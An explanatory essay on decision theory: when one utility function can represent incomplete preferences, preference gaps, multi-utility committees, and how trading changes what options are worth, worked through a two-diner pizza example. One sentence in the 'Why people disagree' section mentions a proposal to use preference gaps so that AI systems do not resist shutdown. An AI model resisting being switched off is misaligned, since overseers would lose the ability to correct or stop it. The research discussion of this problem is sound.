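# When a single utility function can represent preferences over options that will be traded on

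## The question and the ideas it rests on

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might choose, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number. Economists and philosophers use such functions to put an agent's preferences on one scale, and much theory assumes that a suitable scale exists. Sometimes none does, because a person may have no view about which of two unlike options is better, or a group may not agree on which is better. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), it is doubtful that an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

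Someone who can trade may value an option less for itself than for what they can later exchange it for. They therefore rank the results they finally want and, separately, the options worth holding along the way. The question is how to tell whether a single utility function can represent either ranking, and what to add when it can't.

### One pizza, two people

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate the problem with an example in which they share one pizza. Several times during the evening (say, three), someone offers to replace their pizza with another, chosen at random. They accept only if both prefer the new topping, so either can block a swap. This is the veto rule. Their utilities are as follows.

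| Topping | David | John | Both prefer it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | cheese |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | cheese, mushroom |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | cheese |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | all the others |

Five toppings make ten pairs, and David and John agree on eight of them. Both rank sausage first, cheese last, and pepperoni above mushroom. But David prefers anchovy to both mushroom and pepperoni, while John prefers either of those to anchovy. So the two men, taken as one agent, have no preference between anchovy and mushroom or between anchovy and pepperoni.

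Under this rule, what they eat can depend on the order of the offers. Suppose they start with cheese and are offered anchovy, then pepperoni. They take the anchovy. John would then switch to pepperoni, but David vetoes it, so they eat anchovy. If the offers come in the opposite order, they eat pepperoni (own working). Both results follow the veto rule, but someone who saw only one of the two evenings might wrongly conclude that the pair prefers one topping to the other.

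### Options and outcomes

An outcome is what the agent ends up with when no trades remain. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) also requires a final outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If John cares who sold him the pizza, then getting the same pepperoni pizza from one seller or from another are two different outcomes.

An option is something the agent can hold or choose now and may later exchange for something else. A mushroom pizza is an option while offers are still coming in and part of an outcome once the two men sit down to eat. Economists face the same ambiguity when they describe preferences over bundles of goods. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person's preference between wood and bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

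An outcome's terminal value is how much an agent wants it for its own sake, and the numbers in the table are terminal values. An option's instrumental value is how much it is worth at a given time because of the outcomes it can lead to. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the difference with vegetarians who hold sausage pizzas and want to swap them for mushroom. With enough of these vegetarians around, mushroom becomes very valuable to hold, although neither man much wants to eat it.

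If one more offer will come tonight, and it is certain to be sausage in exchange for mushroom, then holding mushroom is worth 4 to each man, because each knows he will end up with sausage (own working). Anchovy can't be traded for anything, so it is still worth 3 to David and 1 to John. Both now prefer holding mushroom to holding anchovy, although they disagreed about that pair when they ranked the pizzas as dinner. If the vegetarian goes home, mushroom drops back to 1 for David and 2 for John, and they disagree again.

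An agent is myopic if it chooses by terminal value alone, ignoring later trades. John and David are myopic in the example as first described, since they accept or refuse each swap by looking up the options in the table.

### Having no preference

"No preference" covers two different attitudes, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023, writing as EJT) distinguishes them by whether a preference results when one of the two options is made slightly better.

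His first case is a choice between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. The agent prefers neither, but adding a dollar to one pot makes the agent prefer it, and removing a dollar makes the agent prefer the other. This is indifference, a lack of preference that any small improvement to one option ends. His second case is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent again prefers neither, but may well still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. This is a preference gap, a lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to one option.

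The anchovy pairs are gaps. If the two men hold pepperoni and are offered anchovy with a dollar taped to the box, John still says no, unless a dollar means more to him than the difference between his second-favourite topping and his fourth. David would still refuse to trade anchovy for pepperoni. Two identical pepperoni pizzas would be a case of indifference, because a dollar on either box would decide the matter for both men (own working). A gap need not withstand every improvement, and John would probably accept the anchovy pizza if it came with a few hundred dollars. In a borderline case, two things look like a gap but the slightest worsening of either one settles the choice. Gustafsson counts that as indifference, so that "gap" marks a difference in what the agent would do.

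Preferences are complete when they contain no gaps, meaning that for every pair of options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices. An agent can lack such a judgement and still choose. As Thornley points out, someone who picks at random between the egg and the album does not become indifferent by doing so. If preferences were nothing more than choices, they would all be complete, because an agent faced with two options has to take one of them.

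The other standard condition is transitivity. If an agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence is that an agent who violates transitivity can lose money by trading in a circle. In Gustafsson's version, a new professor prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, which leaves him with his original contract and $60 less. John and David can't lose money this way. Although their preferences have gaps, every swap they accept raises the number in both columns of the table, so no series of accepted swaps can bring them back to a pizza they have given up.

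### Numbers for order and numbers for risk

A utility representation of an agent's preferences assigns each option a number so that the agent prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number. David and John each have one, but together they do not have one when the five pizzas are treated as outcomes. This is because their combined preferences are strongly incomplete, which means that they prefer one option to another but do not rank a third, here anchovy, against either.

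The numbers in such a representation need only get the order right, which is enough for choosing between pizzas but not between risks. A lottery, in this literature, is a list of outcomes with the probability of each, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by those probabilities. In John's column, a coin toss between cheese and sausage has an expected utility of (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, so he should prefer pepperoni for certain, at 3. Changing his number for sausage from 4 to 10 leaves his order over the five pizzas unchanged but raises the coin toss's expected utility to 5, so he should now prefer the coin toss to pepperoni (own working). Averaging the numbers is therefore meaningless if they represent only order.

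Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to make the distances between the numbers meaningful. We can offer John a lottery between his worst pizza, cheese, and his best, sausage, and adjust the chances until he likes the lottery exactly as much as pepperoni. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of sausage and a one-quarter chance of cheese, pepperoni sits three quarters of the way up his scale, which is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, because multiplying all of John's numbers by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent. So the fact that David and John both give sausage a 4 doesn't show that they want it equally, and adding up a row of the table requires a further assumption about how their scales compare.

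Expected utility matters here even if no one ever offers the two men a gamble, because an option that they may trade on is itself a kind of lottery. Suppose the vegetarian has only an even chance of turning up, and that otherwise they eat the mushroom pizza. Holding mushroom is then worth (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 to David and (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 to John. David would prefer mushroom if the trade were certain, but now he prefers anchovy, which is worth 3 to him, while John still prefers mushroom, so their preferences differ again (own working). We couldn't work this out from numbers that recorded only the order of each man's preferences.

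### Filling the gaps

A completion is a ranking without gaps that keeps every strict preference of the original. For the pizzas, every completion ranks cheese, mushroom, pepperoni and sausage in that order from worst to best, and only the position of anchovy, somewhere between cheese and sausage, can vary. Anchovy can go below mushroom, level with mushroom, between mushroom and pepperoni, level with pepperoni, or above pepperoni, which makes five completions (own working). The lowest position gives John's ranking and the highest gives David's. The ranking with anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni is neither John's nor David's.

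*Why Subagents?* (2019), an earlier essay by Wentworth, describes a standard method for constructing a completion of any finite set of preferences without cycles. The method draws an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it, lines the options up so that all the arrows point forward, and uses each option's place in the line as its utility. Many decision theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, require only that any gaps in a rational agent's preferences could be filled without breaking transitivity or any other requirement.

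The meaning of a completion is less clear. Sometimes a gap in an agent's preferences reflects only ignorance, and thinking harder would reveal a preference the agent already had. In other cases, several ways of filling the gap are equally open, or the options differ in ways the agent cannot weigh against each other at all. Wentworth objects that his own line-up method treats every gap as the first kind. John and David have no hidden preference between anchovy and pepperoni, and they keep whichever they already have.

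### Who the committee is

Wentworth proposed replacing the single hidden ranking with a committee of several utility functions, which prefers x to y only if all of them agree. Such a committee can exactly reproduce any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. The order dimension of the ranking is the smallest number of members needed. For the pizzas it is two, because David and John together can reproduce the gaps and a single utility function cannot. Wentworth's committee approves a change that leaves no member worse off, while the veto rule requires every member to gain. The two rules give the same result here because neither David nor John rates any two pizzas equally.

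The members can be two standards held by one agent, as well as people. For example, a diner may want pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and want mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. Wentworth suggested that human minds may work roughly like this. His other main example was a financial market, whose members are its traders. What a market will accept depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, so two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer.

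### Why people disagree

In a 2019 essay, Wentworth argued that an agent need not lose anything by having gaps in its preferences. Such an agent never trades in a cycle, and it need not follow a dominated strategy, meaning a plan whose result it likes less than that of another plan it could have followed. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, objected that the members of a committee can make contracts as well as trade goods, and that they will use contracts to fill the gaps. Wentworth came to agree. In a 2023 essay, he and Lorell reversed his earlier claim, arguing that a committee that never waives a veto does pass up gains, because its members could do better by agreeing beforehand to let some swaps through. They offer this as an intuitive argument and leave a rigorous version to others. Four months earlier, Thornley had argued that an agent can keep its gaps and still avoid every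 dominated strategy if it takes into account what it has already turned down. He had also proposed using gaps to build AI systems that do not resist being switched off, and that proposal prompted Wentworth and Lorell to write up their argument. Much of the dispute is about which plans count as available to the agent.

The first step is to test whether one utility function fits an agent's ranking of outcomes. The next is to work out what each option is worth at each time, given the trades that may follow, and repeat the test on those values, since trade can close gaps in the ranking, where the agent leaves two options unranked, or open new ones. If gaps remain, one approach is to complete the ranking, after deciding whether the completion must respect the agent's preferences over risks as well as its order of options. The other is to leave the gaps and find a rule that keeps the agent from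 losing because of them. The last step is to compare the result with what the agent does. An agent may refuse a swap because it has not ranked the two options, because it is indifferent between them, or because it hopes for a better offer later.

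## Testing whether a fixed ranking fits one utility function

Suppose no more offers are coming, so each pizza is only a possible dinner and David and John's joint preferences over the five pizzas stay fixed. If one utility function fits those preferences, it must give the same number to any two pizzas the men don't rank, because different numbers would imply a preference.

### The test

If the list contains three options, A, B and C, such that the agent prefers B to A but does not rank C against either, the agent's preferences are strongly incomplete and no utility function fits them.

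Wentworth and Lorell show why in *Why Not Subagents?*, with mushroom as A, pepperoni as B and anchovy as C. The two men have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so a single utility function must give all three the same utility. But both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Of the ten possible trios of the five pizzas, only this one produces a contradiction (own working), but one contradiction is enough to rule out a single utility function.

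The problem can arise for one person as well as for a committee. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines someone who thinks that about $1,000 is the right sum to allocate to something, and who likes sums less the further they are from it. This person prefers $955 to $950, but may have no sure preference between $1,080 and either amount.

The test doesn't depend on why the agent has no preference. Fishburn uses "indifference" for every case in which someone prefers neither option, whether they see no real difference, are unsure, or find the two impossible to compare. Someone can fail the test just because they can't detect small differences. For example, someone might clearly prefer black coffee to coffee with a thousand grains of sugar, but be unable to taste a one-grain difference. If sugar is added one grain at a time, some cup will be the first that they like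 less than black coffee. They prefer black coffee to that cup, but they have no preference between the previous cup and black coffee, or between the previous cup and that one (own working).

### Why passing can be enough

If the list is finite and the agent's preferences are transitive, passing the test guarantees that a utility function exists. The proof sorts the options into groups, orders the groups and numbers them. Wentworth and Lorell build their groups by merging smaller sets step by step, but a quicker method gives the same result.

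Two options belong to the same group if the agent has no preference between them. We are assuming that if the agent has a preference between two options, it also has a preference between any third option and at least one of those two. So if it has no preference between x and y, and none between y and z, it has none between x and z. Each option therefore belongs to exactly one group, and the agent has a preference between two options exactly when they are in different groups.

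Now suppose the agent prefers s, in one group, to t, in another, and let u be another member of t's group. The agent must rank s against u. If it preferred u to s, transitivity would make it prefer u to t, which can't happen inside a group. So it prefers s to u. The same reasoning covers the other members of s's group, so the agent prefers everything in that group to everything in t's. Transitivity also rules out cycles among the groups, so they form a single line from worst to best. If we number the groups in that order and give each option its group's number, the agent prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number.

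If the restaurant runs out of pepperoni, for example, the remaining four pizzas pass the test. Cheese forms one group with utility 0, mushroom and anchovy form a second with utility 1, and sausage forms a third with utility 2 (own working).

Wentworth and Lorell require only acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity and isn't enough. Acyclicity means that the agent's preferences never lead in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers B to A and A to C, but has no preference between B and C. These preferences contain no cycle, and they pass the test because each option is ranked against at least one of the others. But no utility function can represent them, because it would have to give B a higher number than A, A a higher number than C, and B and C the same number (own working). The gap in the proof is at the step that orders the groups, because B and C belong to one group and A would have to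 go both below and above it.

This doesn't undermine the pizza example. If David and John both prefer one pizza to a second and the second to a third, then both prefer the first to the third, so their joint preferences must be transitive. It does matter when we know only that an agent never trades in a circle.

A standard condition called negative transitivity deals with both problems. It requires that whenever the agent prefers x to y, any third option z is worse than x, better than y, or both. The name comes from an equivalent form: if the agent doesn't prefer x to y and doesn't prefer y to z, then it doesn't prefer x to z.

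For transitive preferences, negative transitivity amounts to the absence of strong incompleteness. Negative transitivity requires that whenever the agent prefers x to y, any option z is worse than x or better than y. Suppose the agent ranks z against at least one of x and y. If z is better than x, it is also better than y by transitivity, and if z is worse than y, it is also worse than x. Otherwise, z is already worse than x or better than y, so the condition holds in every case. If the agent ranks z against neither x nor y, the condition fails. It also fails in the example with B, A and C, because the agent prefers A to C but B is neither worse than A nor better than C (own working).

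Fishburn proves that for any finite or countably infinite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when preferences are negatively transitive and asymmetric. Asymmetric means that the agent never prefers both x to y and y to x. Together these conditions imply transitivity, so it doesn't need a separate test. The conditions are demanding, and Fishburn thinks that assuming them credits people with "a rather uncanny power of preferential judgment".

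An infinite list may have no worst option, so we can't always number the groups from the bottom. Fishburn instead numbers them one at a time, giving each new group a number above all the earlier ones, below them all, or between its two nearest neighbours. There is always room, because there is a fraction between any two numbers. This method fails when the options vary continuously, and a utility function may then not exist even for an agent with no gaps. Suppose John judged pizzas by the amount of pepperoni and used the width of the crust only to break ties. Each amount of pepperoni would need its own stretch of numbers, running from the narrowest crust to the widest, and no two stretches could overlap. Fishburn explains in a later survey, *Ordinal measurement*, why this is impossible. Every stretch would contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, and there are too few fractions for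 each amount of pepperoni to have its own.

### Gaps on a short list

When the restaurant runs out of pepperoni, David and John disagree about mushroom and anchovy as much as before, but their preferences now pass the test. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences weakly incomplete if they leave two options unranked but are not strongly incomplete. They treat an agent with such preferences as a utility maximizer that gives the unranked options equal utility.

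They do note that a textbook utility maximizer will swap freely between two options of equal utility, whereas their agent may refuse to swap in either direction. They suggest ignoring this difference by supposing that the agent needs a small incentive to trade, like a dealer who buys at slightly less than the selling price. That is reasonable for two identical pepperoni pizzas, but less so for mushroom and anchovy, where an extra dollar would not get the agent to swap.

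We can show this by adding one more option to the list, a mushroom pizza with a dollar taped to the box. Both men prefer it to a plain mushroom pizza. John also prefers it to anchovy, but David still prefers anchovy if a dollar matters less to him than the difference between the toppings. Mushroom with a dollar, plain mushroom, and anchovy are now a trio that fails the test (own working). No utility function fits the longer list, although the men's tastes haven't changed.

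The same method works for any preference gap. If we add a slightly improved version of one of the two options to the list, the agent prefers it to the original but doesn't rank either version against the other option. If the agent were instead indifferent between the two original options, it would prefer the improved version to both, and the improved version would go into a higher group. On the full menu, pepperoni already serves the same purpose as the dollar, because both men prefer it to mushroom but David wouldn't give up anchovy for it.

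A commenter on the 2023 essay asked whether preference gaps are a kind of weak incompleteness, in which case the proof would already cover them. A gap can count as weak incompleteness only if the list leaves out every option that would reveal it. If the agent can receive or pay small amounts of money, almost any gap will have such an option. Whether incompleteness is weak or strong therefore depends on the list as well as the agent. Whether the agent has a gap between two options or is indifferent between them depends only on how it regards those two options.

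If an agent has no preference between two options and its preferences pass the test, a useful precaution is to add a slightly better version of one option and test again. The size of the improvement matters. If it is three hundred dollars, the agent might prefer the improved version to the other option, which would make its original lack of preference look like indifference. If it is one cent, the agent might not notice it and so not prefer the improved version to the original, and the longer list would pass for the wrong reason.

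The commenter also suspected that an agent with gaps needs only a tiebreaker to have a utility function. This is right for weakly incomplete preferences. Any transitive tiebreaker will work, because it reorders the options inside each group without changing the order of the groups (own working). For strongly incomplete preferences, a transitive tiebreaker can fail. *How vague can one be?* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2004) describes someone who judges options by fairness and turns to efficiency when fairness doesn't rank them. Each standard is transitive, but combining them can produce a cycle. Suppose David and John settle their disagreements by buying the cheaper pizza, and mushroom costs $10, anchovy $11 and pepperoni $12. They choose mushroom over anchovy and anchovy over pepperoni because of the price, and pepperoni over mushroom because they both like it better (own working).

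### What a single function can still record

When no utility function fits, we can use a one-way function, which meets a weaker requirement. It gives x a higher number than y whenever the agent prefers x to y, but it may also do so when the agent has no preference between them. David's utilities and John's are each a one-way function for the pair, because whenever both men prefer x to y, each man's utilities give x the higher number.

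One-way functions exist much more often than utility functions. According to Manzini and Mariotti, Douglas Bridges proved in 1983 that one exists for a finite or countable list exactly when the agent's preferences contain no cycles. Economists usually call them Richter–Peleg functions, after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, who in 1966 and 1970 found conditions that guarantee one exists. Gorno and Monteiro's *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) gives the exact conditions for a list of any size. Its first example has the same structure as the preferences of the agent who prefers B to A and A to C but has no preference between B and C. Assigning 2 to B, 1 to A and 0 to C gives a one-way function for that agent, although no utility function fits.

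Gorno and Monteiro also require that options the agent is indifferent between get equal numbers. If we count the coffee drinker's failure to notice each added grain of sugar as indifference, every cup must get the same number, so black coffee can't get a higher number than very sweet coffee. If we count those failures as gaps instead, we can give each cup a lower number the more sugar it contains (own working).

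The table gives three ways of numbering the pizzas. The first two are one-way functions that give anchovy the same number as another topping. The third needs an extra rule, explained below.

| Topping | Anchovy level with pepperoni | Anchovy level with mushroom | With a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 2 | 6 |
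| Sausage | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A one-way function doesn't show where the gaps are. David's numbers put anchovy above pepperoni and John's put it below, but neither column on its own shows that the two men disagree about this pair. A one-way function is still useful for choosing from a menu. If we pick an option with the highest number, the agent doesn't prefer anything else on the menu, since any option it preferred would have a higher number. Among mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, anchovy has the highest of David's numbers and pepperoni has the highest of John's. Both are acceptable choices in this sense, and mushroom isn't highest for either man.

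Gorno and Monteiro show that if preferences are transitive and have a one-way function, then every menu has a one-way function whose top scorers are exactly the acceptable options. For the menu of mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, the function in the table that places anchovy level with pepperoni does this. For the menu of just mushroom and anchovy, both are acceptable, so we need the function that places those two level. No one-way function works for both menus, because it would have to give all three toppings the same number (own working). This is the same contradiction that ruled out a utility function, and here it means we need to change functions when the menu changes.

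Transitivity matters here too. The agent who prefers B to A and A to C doesn't prefer B to C, but every one-way function gives B a higher number than C. Maximizing such a function would therefore never select C from a menu of just B and C.

One function can sometimes record the gaps if we add a margin. In the last column of the table, the two men prefer one pizza to another exactly when its number is at least 3 higher. They prefer pepperoni to mushroom because its number is 3 higher, but anchovy is only 1 above mushroom and 2 below pepperoni, so they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others (own working). Fishburn shows when a fixed margin works for a finite list of options, and also considers a more flexible version in which each option has its own margin. Both versions require that an agent that prefers B to A and D to C also prefers B to C or D to A.

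A preference gap breaks this requirement if it remains after either option is improved. For example, the list could also include anchovy with a dollar and pepperoni with a dollar. Both men prefer each of these to the same pizza without the dollar, but John won't take anchovy with a dollar over plain pepperoni, and David won't take pepperoni with a dollar over plain anchovy (own working). A margin can't model this disagreement, though it is a good way to model a diner who can't taste small differences.

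Manzini and Mariotti avoid the problem by letting the margin depend on the pair of options. They also give a reason to expect rational preferences to have this form. If you prefer a to b and c to d, they argue, you should prefer keeping a and c open to keeping b and d open, and this principle rules out cycles. Without cycles, their method works for any finite list of options, with a margin of zero for pairs that the agent ranks and one for pairs that it doesn't. But the margins are then little more than a list of the unranked pairs, kept alongside a one-way function.

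### Several functions read together

The alternative is to use several utility functions, which economists call a multi-utility representation. The agent considers x at least as good as y exactly when no function gives x a lower number than y, and prefers x to y when at least one function also gives x a higher number.

Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, studied how sets of utility functions can represent preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the requirements for such a representation are surprisingly weak unless the number of functions has to be finite. If the set can be any size, some set of functions represents any "at least as good as" ranking that is transitive and counts every option as at least as good as itself.

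One way to build the set is to create a function for each option z that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If x is at least as good as y, then x is also at least as good as anything that y is at least as good as, so no function gives x less than y. Conversely, if no function gives x less than y, then the function for y, which gives y a 1, must also give x a 1, so x is at least as good as y (own working). On the pizza menu, the function for anchovy gives 1 only to anchovy and sausage, and the function for pepperoni gives 1 only to pepperoni and sausage. These two functions rank anchovy and pepperoni in opposite orders because neither is at least as good as the other.

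These functions contain many ties, which cause problems for the veto rule. The function created for mushroom gives 1 to both mushroom and pepperoni. If a swap required a gain in every function, this one would block the swap from mushroom to pepperoni, which both men want. Ties also make it risky to maximize one function alone, since this one could leave the men with mushroom when they could have had pepperoni.

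Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, fix this by adding a small multiple of a one-way function to every function in the set. For the pizzas, we can take the one-way function that places anchovy level with pepperoni and add a tenth of it to each function. The function for mushroom then gives 1.1 to mushroom and 1.2 to pepperoni, so it no longer blocks the swap, and the disagreements about anchovy remain (own working). Alcantud and colleagues prove that a set suitable for the veto rule exists exactly when the preferences have a one-way function. Maximizing any function in such a set always leads to an acceptable option.

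*Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) notes in its history of the subject that we can recover any such ranking by taking its completions and keeping only the preferences they all share. For the pizzas, David and John don't need all five functions. Their own two rankings are enough, because one puts anchovy first and the other puts it last.

The same preferences can come from different committees, though. Suppose a third diner joins David and John, ranks anchovy above mushroom but below pepperoni, and agrees with them about everything else. This diner will never veto a swap that David and John both want, so the three have the same joint preferences as the two did (own working). The committee could even be one person. In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (2025), Mandler traces incomplete preferences to a person who thinks several utility functions are reasonable ways to decide. When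 those functions conflict, the person will give up some of one good only in return for a large amount of another.

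## Working out what options are worth when they can be traded on

When offers resume, David and John have to consider what they could later trade each pizza for, as well as how it tastes. The test for a single utility function stays the same, but we now apply it to the pizzas' instrumental values, which depend on the offers still to come.

### Two kinds of offer

In the main example of *Why Not Subagents?*, someone offers a new pizza in exchange for whatever the two men are holding. We can call this a replacement offer. Wentworth and Lorell later consider offers that name both pizzas, which we can call named swaps. An offer of sausage for mushroom, for example, is only useful to someone holding mushroom. They point out that these swaps can make it worthwhile to trade down, which means taking a pizza you like less in the hope of exchanging it for one you like more.

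With replacement offers, the pizza in hand doesn't affect which offers come later, so someone eating alone and deciding for himself has no reason to trade down. Suppose John, who is in this position, prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Any later offer he would accept while holding mushroom is also open to him while holding pepperoni, and if no good offer comes, he still has the pepperoni. So pepperoni is worth more to hold, unless a later offer is certain to match or beat it, in which case the two are worth the same. Apart from such ties, his instrumental order is the same as his terminal order.

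This doesn't carry over to a committee, because the pizza in hand affects which offers the members veto. Suppose there is one more replacement offer, equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If the men hold cheese, they will accept anything else, so cheese is worth (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2 to David. If they hold mushroom, they will accept pepperoni or sausage, but John will veto anchovy, so mushroom is worth (1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 1.8 to David. David would therefore rather hold cheese when one offer remains, even though he would rather eat mushroom. The table gives the value of each pizza with one offer remaining (own working).

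| Pizza held, one replacement offer to come | Worth to David | Worth to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 2 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Pepperoni | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Anchovy | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John would rather hold cheese than anchovy, because David would veto any swap from anchovy to mushroom or pepperoni. The men leave two pairs of pizzas unranked when they rank them as dinners, but four when they rank them as things to hold with one offer left. The chance to trade adds two unranked pairs, cheese against mushroom and cheese against anchovy.

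It can also make foresight harmful. Suppose the men hold cheese and two replacement offers are coming. If they are myopic, they accept the first offer, whatever it is, and their prospects are worth 2.68 to each man. If they look ahead, David vetoes mushroom and John vetoes anchovy, and their prospects fall to 2.48 for David and 2.64 for John (own working). David gains 0.2 by blocking mushroom, but John loses 0.6. John gains 0.4 by blocking anchovy, but David loses 1.2. Both men would do better if neither used these vetoes, but looking ahead doesn't give either man a reason to stop.

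### Working back from the last offer

The usual way to calculate instrumental values is backward induction, which starts at the end, when no trades remain, and works back one step at a time. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates this with a one-player game. The player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the final number earns points.

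If the points equal the final number, then with one turn left 97 is worth 99, because the best move is to add 2. 45 is worth 90, because the player can double it, while 60 is worth only 62 (own working). A player who understood this would trade 60 for 45. A number's value with two turns left is the highest value, with one turn left, of any number the player can move to. The same step gives the values with three turns left, and so on back to the start, so terminal utility is applied directly only to the final numbers.

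Two changes adapt this method to David and John. Chance decides which offers come, so we average over the possible offers instead of picking the best move. And a swap needs both men's consent, so we have to keep two sets of values and update them together:

1. With no offers left, each pizza is worth its terminal utility to each man.
2. With one offer left, take each pizza they might hold and each offer that might come. If both men value the offered pizza more than the one they hold, they swap, and otherwise they keep what they have.
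3. For each man separately, average the values of what they end up with, weighting each by the probability of the offer. The result is what the pizza is worth to him with one offer left.
4. Use these new values to repeat steps 2 and 3 for two offers left, then three, and so on.
5. For each number of offers left, say that the pair prefers x to y when x is worth more to both men, and apply the test.

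If V(x, k) is what pizza x is worth to one of the men when k offers are still to come, then V(x, 0) is his terminal utility for x, and for larger k

V(x, k) = the sum, over all possible offers, of (probability of the offer) × V(what they hold afterwards, k − 1).

What they hold afterwards depends on both men's values, so we have to calculate David's and John's columns together. Suppose they are certain to be offered pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, and will get no other offers. If John could decide alone, anchovy would be worth 3 to him, because he would take the pepperoni. But David will veto the swap, so anchovy is worth only 1 to John (own working).

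Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman (2007) study this dependence in *Search by Committee*, where a group has to decide when to stop looking. They give the example of a couple who view rental properties one at a time and decide after each one whether to take it. In their model, each member's value for each new option is an independent random draw, a rejected option is gone for good, and waiting makes members worse off. They prove that committee members are always less picky than someone searching alone.

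For instance, suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each period of waiting reduces the value of what comes next by a tenth. Someone searching alone should accept anything above about 0.63 (own working). If two people must both agree, Albrecht and colleagues find that each should accept anything above about 0.515. Someone searching alone will make later choices in their own interests, but one member of a couple may love a flat that the other rejects. Where a majority is enough, the others may also accept a flat that a member dislikes. These risks make further searching less valuable, so each member settles for less.

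The same effect changes how members regard risk. A person searching alone never loses when the options become more varied around the same average, because they can skip the bad ones and keep the good ones, but a committee member can lose because the others may vote differently. Still, if members are patient enough, requiring everyone's consent gives each of them a higher expected payoff than any other voting threshold.

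Another advantage of the veto rule in the pizza example is that it determines what happens when the two men disagree, which we must know to use backward induction. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied that the agent can still reason backward by predicting what it would do if offered each trade. In his example, an agent can swap mushroom for anchovy, and then has a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni for the anchovy. If the agent would accept that offer with probability p, taking the anchovy amounts to a lottery that gives pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise.

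The value of the anchovy therefore depends on p, which the agent's preferences don't determine, because it has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Under the veto rule, p is 0, and anchovy is worth 3 to David and 1 to John. If the men tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, p would be one half, and anchovy would be worth 2.75 to David and 1.5 to John. If David would always allow the swap, p would be 1, and anchovy would be worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, which is as much as John gets from eating mushroom (own working). Someone with a single utility function doesn't face this problem, because options that tie are worth the same, so the choice between them doesn't affect the value of earlier options. With a gap, we have to say how the agent will choose before we can value any option that leads to that choice.

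### Sausage for mushroom

The vegetarians' offer of sausage for mushroom is a named swap. Suppose the only offers still to come are n possible offers of this swap, each turning up independently with probability 0.25. The chance that none turns up is 0.75^n, so the chance of at least one is e = 1 − 0.75^n.

Both men will trade for sausage when they can, because they value it at 4, more than any other pizza. If they hold mushroom, they will end up with sausage with probability e and with mushroom otherwise. Holding mushroom is therefore worth (1 − e) × 1 + e × 4 = 1 + 3e to David and (1 − e) × 2 + e × 4 = 2 + 2e to John. Nobody is offering anything for the other four pizzas, so those pizzas keep their terminal values. Pepperoni is still worth 2 to David and 3 to John, and anchovy is still worth 3 to David and 1 to John.

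The table shows how mushroom compares with pepperoni and anchovy as the number of chances grows, and whether one utility function fits the ranking of all five pizzas (own working).

| Chances left (n) | e | Mushroom to David | Mushroom to John | Mushroom or pepperoni? | Mushroom or anchovy? | Does one function fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | pepperoni | no preference | no |
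| 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 | pepperoni | no preference | no |
| 2 | 0.4375 | 2.31 | 2.88 | no preference | no preference | yes |
| 3 | 0.578 | 2.73 | 3.16 | mushroom | no preference | no |
| 4 | 0.684 | 3.05 | 3.37 | mushroom | mushroom | yes |

The answers change because David and John start to value mushroom above the other two pizzas at different points. David values mushroom above pepperoni once e passes 1/3, and John does once e passes 1/2. David values mushroom above anchovy once e passes 2/3, while John does whatever e is.

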